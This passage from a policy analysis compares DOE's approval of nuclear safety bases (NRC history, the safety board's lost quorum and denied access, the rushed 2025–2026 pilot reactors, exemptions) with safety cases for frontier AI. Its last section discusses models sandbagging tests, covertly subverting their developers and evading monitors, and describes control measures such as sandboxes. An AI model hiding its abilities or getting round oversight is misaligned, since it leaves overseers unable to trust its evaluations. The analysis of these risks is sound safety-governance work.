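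The NRC's work at Hanford is more relevant, because it involved a large and unusual plant for treating radioactive waste. For more than three years from 1997, NRC staff helped DOE prepare to regulate the plant, which a private company was then meant to own. They identified over two dozen significant issues with the design and with DOE's approach to approving it, including the influence of cost, schedule and capacity on the reviews. DOE gave up the private arrangement in May 2000 and returned to its usual approval process. When the NRC looked at the project again in 2008, it concluded that DOE's process for approving its own plant would protect the public if properly implemented. It still saw a conflict between DOE's roles, however, and suggested more separation between the people who regulated the plant and those who managed its construction.

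A further problem with a transfer to the NRC is that the commission is losing staff and its independence is in doubt. A ProPublica analysis in Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear* found that more than 400 people had left the NRC since President Trump took office in January 2025, with especially heavy losses among those who handle reactor and materials safety. Trump fired one of its commissioners in June 2025. At a meeting that summer, a DOE lawyer told colleagues to assume that the NRC would do whatever they told it. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, the White House proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time staff in fiscal year 2027. The NRC maintains that it still reviews every application independently. But moving approval to a separate agency removes the conflict of interest only if the president and DOE let that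 agency reach its own conclusions.

### What the safety board can and cannot do

Because Congress never passed the legislation, the DNFSB remains the main outside check on the weapons sites. It reviews the design of new facilities, monitors their construction and examines DOE's safety standards. Its inspectors at the larger sites publish regular reports, and much of the public record about PF-4 depends on them. The board can require reports and briefings from DOE. If it finds an imminent or severe threat, its recommendation also goes to the president, who decides whether to accept it.

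The board cannot approve a safety basis or stop work, and it has no role at facilities outside the defense program, which made up 51 of the 205 in GAO's survey.

The board's influence depends on what DOE does with its advice. DOE accepted all the early recommendations, but took up to 11 years to satisfy the board on some of them. In 2008, ten of the 19 recommendations issued since 1995 were still open. The board had issued between five and seven a year in the early 1990s, but no more than three a year from about 1995 through 2007. DOE later rejected a 2019 recommendation about the tritium facilities at Savannah River, where workers could receive large radiation doses after an earthquake and fire.

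In Recommendation 2020-1, the board concluded that DOE's regulations, directives and standards did not contain enough firm requirements to ensure adequate protection at defense nuclear facilities. The board was criticizing the rules themselves, so it did not count facilities where loose rules had led to a bad approval. The most important commitment in DOE's response plan was a new order on safety bases that would turn ambiguous expectations into clear duties. Experts from industry, DOE and the board helped draft the order. DOE also promised new editions of its standard for hazard categories and its standard for federal review, DOE-STD-1104.

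The order and the review standard were due in December 2024 and the hazard standard in June 2025. In May 2025 DOE wrote that it could not give a date for any of them until it understood the effects of changes within the department. All three were still outstanding in July 2026, so DOE had not delivered the firmer requirements it had promised when it loosened the status of its standards the next month.

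### The loss of a quorum

The board should have five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It lost its quorum at the end of January 2025 when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired, leaving two members. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, completed his term on October 18. Patricia Lee has been the only member since then, and her term runs until October 2027.

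Before leaving, Summers delegated some of the board's powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from DOE. The technical staff and site inspectors have kept working. But without a quorum the board cannot issue a formal recommendation, the only measure the energy secretary is legally required to accept or reject in public. So when the board objected to the PF-4 safety analysis in October 2025, it could not make a recommendation. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty 2025) quotes a coalition of advocacy groups that also feared for the board's ability to hold hearings.

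Some DOE career officials have since cited the board's lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering its requests. The board replies that DOE is legally required to cooperate no matter how many members the board has.

### Eight denials of access

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that it had no denials of access to report for the first half of 2025. For the second half, it again reported no formal denials but described long delays. In the worst case, its staff spent five months trying to discuss fire protection with NNSA for an underground laboratory in Nevada. The laboratory is used for subcritical experiments, which test weapons materials without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Meanwhile, NNSA's leaders conditionally approved an exemption from fire safety requirements, although the agency's own expert analysis had found no technical justification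 for one.

By July 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's problems with access had become much worse. The Board (2026) reported eight explicit denials of access in six months and called these problems the most significant in its history.

| What the board's staff asked for | What NNSA did |
|---|---|
| To listen to NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | Ended their access; supplied the slides |
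| Regular reports and startup notices from the Nevada field office | Stopped sending them; later sent redacted copies |
| The schedule of safety basis work in Nevada | Stopped sending it; later supplied a redacted copy |
| Weekly highlights from the field office at Y-12, a uranium plant in Tennessee | Ended their access |
| To observe planning meetings on infrastructure upgrades | Refused |
| The technical reviews behind two exemptions from Part 830 at Pantex, the warhead assembly plant in Texas | Refused |
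| To observe council meetings on subcritical experiments | Refused |
| The schedule of those experiments | Refused |

Some of these refusals were partial, and the staff still received slides or redacted documents. Others affected the approval process directly. Without the safety basis schedule, which lists when a contractor's analysis will reach federal reviewers, the staff may learn of a document too late to comment. At PF-4, the staff raised their concerns early enough for the field office to pass many of them on to Triad.

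The board treated a longer list of unanswered requests as denials in practice. NNSA had paused its cooperation with a review of the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at Pantex. DOE had not handed over a completed study of pit production that its own Office of Enterprise Assessments had done, or a draft plan for increasing production whose scope included reducing safety basis requirements. An outside adviser to an AGI program would have the same trouble if the agency in charge could decide which test results and schedules the adviser saw.

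### DOE's grounds and the board's answer

Two senior officials, one from NNSA and one from the Office of Environmental Management, set out DOE's position in a memorandum to field managers on March 10, 2026. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached it to a letter of complaint to the energy secretary in April. The officials wrote that DOE must cooperate fully with the board's lawful work, but that field offices had reported requests going beyond what the law permits. They gave four limits:

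- The board advises and cannot direct operations, so field offices may disregard any instructions its staff give on the spot.
- The board may review only standards now in force, so DOE will not share drafts or internal deliberations, which executive privilege protects.
- The board has no authority over facilities that are not both nuclear and part of the defense program.
- The law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions.

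Anyone who doubts whether a request falls within these limits must withhold the information and refer the matter to headquarters and DOE's lawyers.

The first and third points restate limits that the board accepts, although it objects to how NNSA has used the third to justify redactions. The board has the stronger argument on the other two. The law entitles it to whatever access "the Board considers necessary to carry out its responsibilities", and the secretary may deny access only to a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the access for their duties. DOE claimed a similar right to decide on access in a 2018 order. Congress responded by amending the law, which now forbids the board to publish deliberative material that it receives from DOE. That provision would be pointless if DOE could withhold such material. On weapons, the memorandum omits the next sentence of the statute,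 which entitles the board to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work.

DOE may have a stronger case for some individual refusals, because a meeting can cover many buildings that have nothing to do with defense nuclear work. It has not made that case to the board. The board's acting general counsel asked DOE's lawyers for a meeting on March 18 and had received no reply by late April. The secretary then did not answer the April letter by the May 30 deadline. The memorandum also cannot account for all the denials, since NNSA had already cut off the safety call and the Nevada reports in January.

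The dispute continued into the autumn. At the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) on November 12, where Connery was one of the speakers, the organizers accused DOE of weakening safety rules to raise weapons production and criticized the White House for leaving the board's seats empty. On November 23, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

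## Approval under deadlines: exemptions and the 2025–2026 reactor program

Throughout 2025 and 2026, Part 830 barred a contractor from starting up a new nuclear facility until a federal official had approved its safety basis. Over the same period, the president gave the Department of Energy (DOE) a public deadline for starting up new reactors, DOE rewrote the orders that its reviewers apply, and NNSA granted exemptions at two weapons sites. This allows a rough comparison, because the approvers' standards and incentives changed while the duty to obtain approval stayed the same.

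### An instruction to approve three reactors

President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, on reactor testing at the Department of Energy (DOE), on May 23, 2025. According to DOE's *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026), the order gave the department 90 days to start revising its regulations and procedures to "significantly expedite" the approval of advanced reactors. Qualified test reactors at DOE sites were to be safely operational within two years of a substantially complete application. The order also told the energy secretary to set up a pilot program for reactors outside the national laboratories and to approve at least three of them, with the goal that each would reach criticality (a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction) by July 4, 2026.

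The secretary had to approve three reactors, though reaching criticality by the July date was only a goal. DOE had not yet chosen any applicants when he received this instruction. He could reject any particular design as long as enough others were acceptable.

DOE picked 11 reactor projects from 10 companies in August 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). The companies pay their own costs and need DOE's authorization instead of a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). DOE relies on a provision of the Atomic Energy Act that covers reactors built under contract with the department and "for the account of" it. Before these projects, DOE had mostly used its authority for a handful of reactors on government property.

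NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) describes a recording of a June 2025 meeting between officials and company executives. The officials explained that safety staff based mainly at Idaho National Laboratory would rewrite DOE's orders for these reactors. Seth Cohen, the DOE lawyer responsible for carrying out the president's nuclear orders, told the executives, "Our job is to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier." A reviewer with that job can still reject a bad analysis, but the remark leaves little doubt that the department was more worried about holding up a safe reactor than about approving an unsafe one.

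DOE also borrowed reviewers from the NRC. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance explains that DOE trains them in its own safety requirements and settles their unresolved technical concerns through its Idaho office's procedure rather than the NRC's process for differing professional opinions. The arrangement adds to DOE's expertise without giving the NRC a say in approval.

### The rewritten orders

DOE has to give public notice and take comments before it changes a regulation such as Part 830, but it can change its internal orders without doing either. In the second half of 2025, it rewrote more than a dozen orders for the new reactors and shared them with the companies, without the public knowing they existed. NPR obtained copies, compared them with the earlier versions, and found that officials had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total.

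The content of the cuts is a better guide to their effect on safety than the page count, because a shorter order can be just as strict if it only drops repetition. Officials had removed the requirement to assign an engineer to each of a reactor's critical safety systems. They had also raised the worker radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation, cut back record keeping and security requirements, and loosened protections for groundwater. Thinner records can hinder later investigations. Because most of the review files at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant were missing, investigators could not find out why federal reviewers had accepted some changes.

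The orders also dropped the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle, which requires operators to keep radiation exposure below the legal limit where they reasonably can. Without it, a company could use less concrete shielding and let workers do longer shifts. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy from 2022 to 2024, told NPR that companies had often applied ALARA too stringently and that it was worth reconsidering. But Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, did not think ALARA had been "incredibly problematic".

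The sequence of decisions is harder to defend. Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved ending ALARA in a January 2026 memo, but officials had begun removing it from the orders as early as the previous August. DOE told NPR that the standards "have not changed". The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) had asked for a memo on removing ALARA from all of DOE's directives and regulations and for drafts of a revised radiation protection rule, but had received neither by July.

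DOE described the copies of the orders it gave the companies as part of an "iterative effort", although those NPR saw were marked "Approved" on their covers. It posted the orders on an Idaho National Laboratory website in early 2026. The laboratory told NPR about the posted orders in response to a records request, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*. When NPR first reported on the orders, one company had already announced approval of its preliminary safety analysis. The applicants were therefore able to read the rules for their own approval several months before independent experts could.

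### Who approves, and at what stage

The new policies kept the main steps of Part 830. Under the Department of Energy (DOE) policy for the program, an official in the Office of Nuclear Energy approves the documented safety analysis. A separate August 2025 order on facility safety still requires officials to review safety bases under DOE-STD-1104-2016, the standard that DOE uses elsewhere (Department of Energy). Formally, a pilot reactor gets the same kind of federal review as a plutonium building.

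Under a companion policy from the Department of Energy (DOE), the Office of Nuclear Energy's own directives replace the department's general ones at these facilities. A new standard, DOE-STD-1271-2025, sets out a streamlined way to meet the office's directives and lets the applicant and DOE negotiate construction and startup milestones as far as the law permits. A company must pass five stages: a partnership agreement, a safety design agreement, the preliminary safety analysis, the final safety analysis and a readiness review.

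The final decision to start a new reactor belongs to the energy secretary. One argument for this is that a cabinet member answers to Congress and the public more directly than a field office manager does. But Secretary Wright also had a presidential instruction to approve three reactors. In February 2026, before the reactors had started, he promised at an air base in Utah that "we will have multiple nuclear reactors critical" by July 4. Anyone in his department who reported a serious flaw in June would have been asking him to break that promise.

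In January 2026 DOE proposed to also give the approving official more power over worker safety. Contractors under the Office of Nuclear Energy could ask the head of the field office, or the official who approves the safety basis, for relief from a worker safety rule. Enforcement staff would have to consult that official before acting against the contractor. DOE argued that the change would speed up decisions and cut paperwork. It would also give someone who had approved a facility a say in whether DOE penalizes the company running it. DOE has otherwise kept nuclear safety enforcement separate from the offices that approve safety bases.

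### The reactors and their dates

The table is based on company announcements and press accounts. All dates are in 2026, and a dash means these sources give no date. They rarely include the date a company submitted its analysis, so it is hard to tell how long the federal reviews took.

| Reactor | Final analysis submitted | Preliminary approval | Final approval | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
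| Antares Mark-0 | — | Announced January 26 | — | June 4 |
| Valar Ward 250 | — | — | — | June 18 |
| Deployable Energy Unity | — | Announced May 22 | Early to mid-June | June 30 |
| Aalo-X | — | — | — (startup authorized June 25) | July 4 |
| Oklo Groves-1 | — | — | — | August 5 |
| Last Energy pilot | By early July | — | October 7 | Not by November 22 |
| Radiant Kaleidos | — | February | Late October | Not by November 22 |
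| Oklo Aurora | — | June | — | Not by November 22 |

Unity has the fullest record. Deployable Energy (2026) announced the preliminary approval on May 22, 106 days after the project began. It announced the final approval 27 days later, on June 18, and the reactor went critical on June 30. Approval of the new analysis for the plutonium facility at Los Alamos took about 22 months, but that is a very different facility, and a small test reactor should take less time to review. Still, federal reviewers had at most a few weeks between the two Unity approvals to examine whatever the company had added or changed.

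The preliminary approval, which a contractor normally needs before buying components or starting to build, also came late in the work. Deployable Energy had already moved the test rig to Idaho and finished manufacturing the fuel by the time it announced its approval. Antares had started machining its reactor's graphite core two weeks before it announced its preliminary approval, and fuel fabrication had been under way since October, according to Patel (2026), in *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*.

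Neither company necessarily broke the rule, because DOE can permit some early work and both were spending their own money, not the government's. But if a reviewer asks for a different core after the company has made one, the company would have to do much more than revise a drawing.

### What had happened by July 4

Four reactors had gone critical by the deadline. "President Trump asked for three," Wright said in a statement from the Department of Energy (2026), and DOE had "delivered four!" Many in the industry had thought the goal unrealistic. Huff had told NPR that research reactors usually take at least two years to build once construction begins.

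DOE's count was generous, because the order asked for reactors outside the national laboratories and DOE's announcements place Aalo-X and Mark-0 at Idaho National Laboratory. Unity was there too, and it came through a successor program that DOE launched in March 2026, according to POWER Magazine's *Deployable Energy’s Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL* (2026). Only Ward 250, in Utah, was clearly outside a laboratory, since accounts differ on whether Aalo's plot is part of the Idaho site. Working at the laboratory may well have made the tests safer. Unity, for example, was installed in an existing room with thick shielding, and more than 100 experienced laboratory staff supported the work.

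More important for judging the approvals, these were mostly physics tests. In zero-power criticality, a reactor sustains a chain reaction without producing significant heat. John Wagner, the director of the Idaho laboratory, stressed that Antares had neither generated electricity nor run at full power. Radioactive fission products build up as a reactor produces energy, so a core that has produced almost no energy has far fewer of them to release in an accident. The safety analysis for such a test can therefore leave out many of the accidents that matter in a power plant.

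Valar went further and began raising the power of Ward 250 in June. The newsletter *The Race to Criticality* (genathekernel, 2026) reports that the reactor powered a computer chip on July 1. But according to Freedom Bunker, DOE gave its first approval covering full-power operation to Radiant in late October. The approvals before the deadline are therefore evidence of how quickly DOE can authorize small, limited tests.

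Starting with limited tests is a sensible way to handle an unfamiliar machine. The Unity team loaded fuel in small steps, measured the response each time, and repeatedly returned the reactor to a state well short of criticality before going on. Oklo's Groves-1 went critical in Texas in August, but DOE did not clear the last of its holds on operations until November (Oklo, 2026). This gave the official a chance to review real operating data before allowing more.

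The experience of two companies that missed the deadline is some evidence that DOE did not approve whatever it received. Last Energy had submitted its final analysis by early July and waited until October 7 for approval. Radiant, which had its preliminary approval in February, waited until late October. Neither case shows that reviewers found a serious flaw, and by then DOE already had its three reactors, so it no longer had a deadline to meet. In late November both companies still had to complete the readiness review, and only four of the original 11 projects had gone critical.

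### Exemptions at the weapons sites

NNSA went further at the Pantex warhead plant by granting exemptions from the regulation itself. Its senior official for safety permanently exempted two projects, the Zone 4 Material Access Area and the Material Staging Capability, from requirements in Subpart B of Part 830, which contains the safety basis rules. When the DNFSB asked for the technical reviews behind the approvals, NNSA refused on June 2, 2026, saying the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

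Both exemptions may have good technical reasons, since Part 830 covers a wide range of facilities and some of its requirements may not suit a particular building. But the one outside body with a legal mandate to examine the reasoning has not seen it. A permanent exemption removes a duty for the life of the facility, so the reasoning behind it should be examined at least as closely as an ordinary safety analysis.

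The fire safety exemption at the Nevada underground laboratory is from an order, not the regulation. NNSA granted it conditionally on September 30, 2025, permanently allowing the laboratory to go without a fire extinguishing system that NNSA had planned to install. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *NNSS Report for October 2025* (2025), the contractor must, as a condition, complete more fire modeling and show that the remaining controls can handle the fires the facility must withstand. The results are due by April 2, 2027.

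NNSA therefore allowed up to 18 months for the analysis that is supposed to justify its decision. The board warned that without the system, nobody could extinguish a fire that had grown past its earliest stage in a test bed with an uncontained experiment. It also warned that such a fire could set off an explosion and spread radioactive material. If the modeling does not support the decision, NNSA would have to put back equipment that it has removed from its plans.

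Plutonium pit production came under the same pressure. On August 19, 2025, the acting head of NNSA chartered a team to improve production. The team's areas of work include reducing safety basis requirements, streamlining waste policy and re-examining the analyses and controls that prevent accidental chain reactions. Such a team could find rules that are in fact wasteful, such as the temporary ones that piled up at Area G. But the charter presents reducing safety basis requirements as a way to increase production. The DNFSB asked for the team's draft plan by October 2025 and has not received it.

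### The 2026 directives and the sunset rule

DOE overhauled about 58 directives in August 2026 but kept federal approval of safety bases. DOE says the revised readiness order applies to category 1 and 2 facilities. A category 3 facility still needs an approved safety basis, but the order does not require readiness checks before startup.

In its announcement, DOE attributed the changes to more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, its auditors, the National Academies and others, who had criticized the directives as needlessly complex. DOE worked on the changes with the leaders of its laboratories, whom the directives bind, but left out the DNFSB. The board had asked in March for the substance of the revisions and for a way to give timely advice, but DOE did not answer by the April deadline. The board later told Congress that it had not seen many of the drafts.

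Part 830 survived another deregulation effort. In May 2026 DOE issued a rule under which many of its regulations will expire, usually after one year, unless the secretary extends them. The rule excludes Parts 820, 830 and 835, which cover enforcement, safety management and radiation protection. Department of Energy (2026) explained that these parts underpin the Price-Anderson system, under which the government indemnifies contractors for nuclear accidents. If they could expire, DOE might have trouble finding contractors willing to work for it.

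DOE based its case for Part 830 on the law and the market for contractors rather than on the need to prevent accidents. That argument gives the regulation a protection that doesn't depend on how much an administration values safety rules, because contractors have their own reason to want it kept. A law for a contractor-run AGI program could create a similar incentive by making federal indemnity conditional on an approved safety case. A firm that wanted the approval requirement repealed would then put its own financial protection at risk.

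The protection covers only the text of the regulation. DOE can still change the orders, the reviewers and the schedule, and it can grant exemptions one at a time.

### Removing duplication or promoting reactors

DOE says it has removed unnecessary rules "without jeopardizing safety". Some of its examples are persuasive. One worker safety standard it wants to drop requires special protection for workers doing fine work with bare hands for more than 10 to 20 minutes below 60.8 degrees Fahrenheit, a common temperature at the Idaho laboratory. Supporters also see a need for somewhere to build prototypes. Breakthrough Journal's *Building Nuclear Reactors the Way Ford Builds Trucks* (2026) argues that the program, if done well, can produce the data and experience that commercial reactors will need.

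Critics think DOE is promoting the reactors it is supposed to judge. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes the pilot program in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* as a way around the NRC's stricter licensing and calls its legal basis dubious. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, said he was "absolutely worried" about the reactors. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, objected mainly to the secrecy, which he thought would damage the public trust that nuclear power needs.

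The critics have the stronger argument about independence. Commercial reactors have had a separate regulator since the 1970s, and the pilot program puts designs meant for the commercial market back under a department that is also trying to get them built. The secretary authorized Aalo's startup in person on June 25 and celebrated it in a press release eleven days later.

The evidence about safety is weaker on both sides. The engineer assigned to each critical safety system had a job to do, so removing that role is hard to describe as removing duplication. The loss might matter little in a small reactor that runs for a few weeks at almost no power, but a great deal in one that runs for years. Critics have not identified a reactor that DOE should have refused. DOE has pointed to the speed of the approvals and the successful startups, neither of which shows that the reviewers asked the right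 questions.

### A second decision by the NRC

Any company that wants to sell its reactors commercially will still need a licence from the NRC. In October 2026 the commission finalized a rule that lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from reactors that DOE or the Department of Defense has authorized. The rule carries out another May 2025 executive order, which directed the commission to focus on new risks rather than revisit those the two departments had already addressed.

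Applicants must show how the earlier work meets the NRC's requirements and account for anything that has changed. The commission says it may then adjust how deeply it reviews each subject. Freedom Bunker reports that the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, aims to review a new kind of reactor in about 18 months and a repeat design in 12, whereas the commission took almost 42 months to review an application from the reactor company NuScale.

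The commission received nearly 140 comments on the proposal, FedScoop reported. Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, both in the pilot program, supported it. Oregon and New York, through their energy agencies, and groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists opposed it. Some commenters worried that classified data would be hard to check and that the two departments accept different levels of risk. The commission added a subsection clarifying that its safety standards had not changed, and stated that nothing in the rule allows it "to forego an independent review".

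This arrangement is better than the pilot program's, at least in principle, because the NRC can use DOE's measurements without accepting its conclusions. For example, it can use DOE's test data on how a core heats up and still judge for itself whether the result is safe enough. An NRC reviewer who lost a technical argument while on loan to DOE could also raise the point again at the licensing stage.

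The second review's thoroughness depends on the people doing it. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced staff, and that interns and fellows would replace them. Reviewers who are short-staffed and under pressure to finish in 18 months will be tempted to rely on DOE's conclusions as well as its data. The NRC's review also comes too late to affect the test reactors, which run on DOE's authority alone.

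### How little a clean record would show

Accounts of the program report no accident at any of the five reactors that private companies have started with DOE's authorization. Even if all five had run continuously from the day they went critical until November 22, their combined operating time would be about two years. If reactors like these had a serious accident on average once every ten years of operation, they would still have about an 82 percent chance of getting through two years without one. The real operating time is much shorter, since Antares has already taken Mark-0 apart to make room for its successor.

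Low power makes the record even less informative, because many of the worst accidents cannot happen in a core that has produced almost no heat. A bad approval can also go unnoticed for a long time. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the ventilation was downgraded more than five years before a release exposed the mistake.

Longer runs will be a harder test. Antares plans to operate its next reactor, Mark-1, at full electrical power for six months in 2027, and Radiant intends to work up to the equivalent of 60 days at full power. Even those runs would provide little evidence about accidents that happen once in a thousand years. To judge the approvals themselves, outside experts would need the safety evaluation reports and the reviewers' comments, including the objections that DOE overruled in the weeks before July 4.

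## Technical evidence: whether an AI developer can write an equivalent safety analysis

Before a federal official can approve a nuclear facility, the contractor has to write a safety analysis worth reviewing. For a plutonium plant, the contractor can weigh the material, model a fire and calculate a dose to compare with DOE's guideline of 25 rem. An AI developer that needed federal sign-off would have to write a comparable analysis of a system whose abilities it discovers mainly by testing.

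AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and railways. An AI safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about how to write one as still "nascent".

### Claims, arguments and evidence

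Work applying the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, dates mainly from 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches what a developer might have written then. In the sketch, the developer claims that its system lacks the capabilities to cause serious harm, breaks that claim into a list of capability "red lines", and gives evidence that the system has not crossed any of them. The sketch is an illustration, and the paper does not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound.

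*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out one argument of this type in detail, for cyberattacks. The paper came from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, and the British government's AI Safety Institute. In its notation, a claim is a statement about the world, evidence is what supports the claim, and an argument is the reason the evidence is enough.

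A claim such as "this system cannot help cyberattackers" is too broad to test. The developer can split it into narrower claims, one for each kind of attack, or replace it with a related, testable claim. For instance, it might replace "the system is bad at finding security flaws" with "the system failed our set of flaw-finding problems". The replacement works only if the problems resemble real ones, so the developer has to state that assumption as a separate claim. The developer also lists "defeaters", the ways the argument could fail. In this format, a reviewer could more easily have noticed that the contractor at WIPP never explained why it assumed that every underground release would last two hours.

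Goemans and colleagues distinguish three arguments a developer could make. It could argue that the system lacks a dangerous ability (inability), that safeguards would stop the system from using it (control), or that the system would behave well even with the ability and the opportunity (trustworthiness). They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood.

### The cyber template, step by step

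The template's top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues express "unacceptable" in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI. Linking test scores to such a number would suggest more rigor than the methods have. Someone outside the safety case must decide how much risk is acceptable, taking the system's benefits into account.

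The developer next divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. It can list conventional attacks and test for them, because defenders have seen them before. It can't test for novel attacks, so it commits to monitor for them after release, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the system offline quickly in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that damage could outpace the monitoring, and that a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has released its model openly can't withdraw it effectively, because other people have copies.

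For the conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must cover at least the easiest risk models. The reasoning is that a system that cannot enable basic attacks probably cannot enable harder ones. That inference is open to question, since a tool that barely helps a beginner might still save an expert weeks of work.

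Each risk model then needs proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag problems, in which the solver must find a hidden string of characters in a target system. They are easy to grade because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. The developer sets the pass mark by measuring how well people at different skill levels do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that security apprentices solve 40 percent of the problems and non-experts solve 10 percent. If non-experts using the AI system also reach 40 percent, the system has raised them to the apprentices' level and the claim fails. A developer could pass more easily by choosing problems its model is bad at, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders validate the choice.

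The developer can run the tests automatically, with the model working alone as an agent, or have volunteers use the model. Experiments with volunteers show more directly what the model adds to a person's skill, but they are expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

Finally, the developer must show that a low score reflects low ability. Better prompts, extra software tools or further training on relevant examples might have raised the score, so the developer should keep trying them until the score stops rising. Even then, a hostile government might have better training examples than the developer. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that existing models were very unlikely to be able to do this. They proposed further training as a check but conceded that it could fail to bring out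 a hidden ability.

The template leaves several claims as unsupported assumptions, including the claim that the developer has identified every important reason a score might be too low. It also treats each claim as either true or false. If a case depended on ten independent claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60 percent. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future work assign probabilities to claims, but they think completeness may be the core problem, because nobody knows how many risk models or test setups are enough.

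An inability argument has also become harder to use for cyberattacks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability has to argue that its control measures would prevent harm or that the model is trustworthy, and evidence for either claim is harder to produce.

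### From templates to company practice

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ranks models by hazard. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could introduce unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI applies these levels to biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. In 2025 it was still developing tests for sandbagging, which it classed as a subject for research.

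OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk assessments the company carries out under California and European Union law. They cover models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal use of models that might circumvent oversight.

OpenAI went further on September 28, 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argued that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

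*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's guidelines. The safety case should cover containment, monitoring, and alignment training, which aims to make the model act as its developers intend. Someone else on the team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk independently, and the people running the training have to respond. Senior leaders review the result, and any of them can veto the run. If OpenAI learns something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, it should immediately begin pausing every affected run.

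The dissent report would record objections and the answers to them, which the field office at WIPP had largely failed to do. But it is an internal document, written by someone who works for the company that wants to train the model.

By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company explained that a model needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders. It also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first work will complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

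- Training gave the models no incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims concern how a model behaves rather than what it can do, and they depend heavily on the last one. If a model could plan subversion without leaving visible signs, finding no problems when testing the second and third claims would provide little assurance. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable.

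In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi called the September guidelines a good list to aim for but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on a list of known risks, and he wanted an attempt at misbehavior to count as an incident even when safeguards prevent it. DOE's rule on unreviewed safety questions similarly requires a contractor to report a flaw in its analysis even if the flaw has caused no harm.

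### Nuclear elements and their AI counterparts

The table matches parts of a nuclear safety basis with the closest equivalents in current AI practice.

| Nuclear element | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard category | OpenAI's High and Critical capability levels | A scale that all developers share |
| Material at risk | The model's dangerous abilities, together with its tools and access | A unit of measurement and an upper limit |
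| Accident scenario | A risk model with an attacker, a method and a target, or a way for the model to escape control | A way to tell whether the list is complete |
| Release fractions | None | Measured values that link an ability to the amount of harm |
| 25 rem guideline | None | An agreed measure of harm and a threshold for it |
| Engineered control | Sandboxes (restricted computing environments), isolated networks and automatic monitors | Evidence that they would hold against a more capable model |
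| Operating limit | No live internet access in training; a time limit for resolving alerts | Legal force, since the company sets its own limits |
| Unreviewed safety question | OpenAI's plan to pause runs when new information undermines a safety case | An outside test of which changes count |

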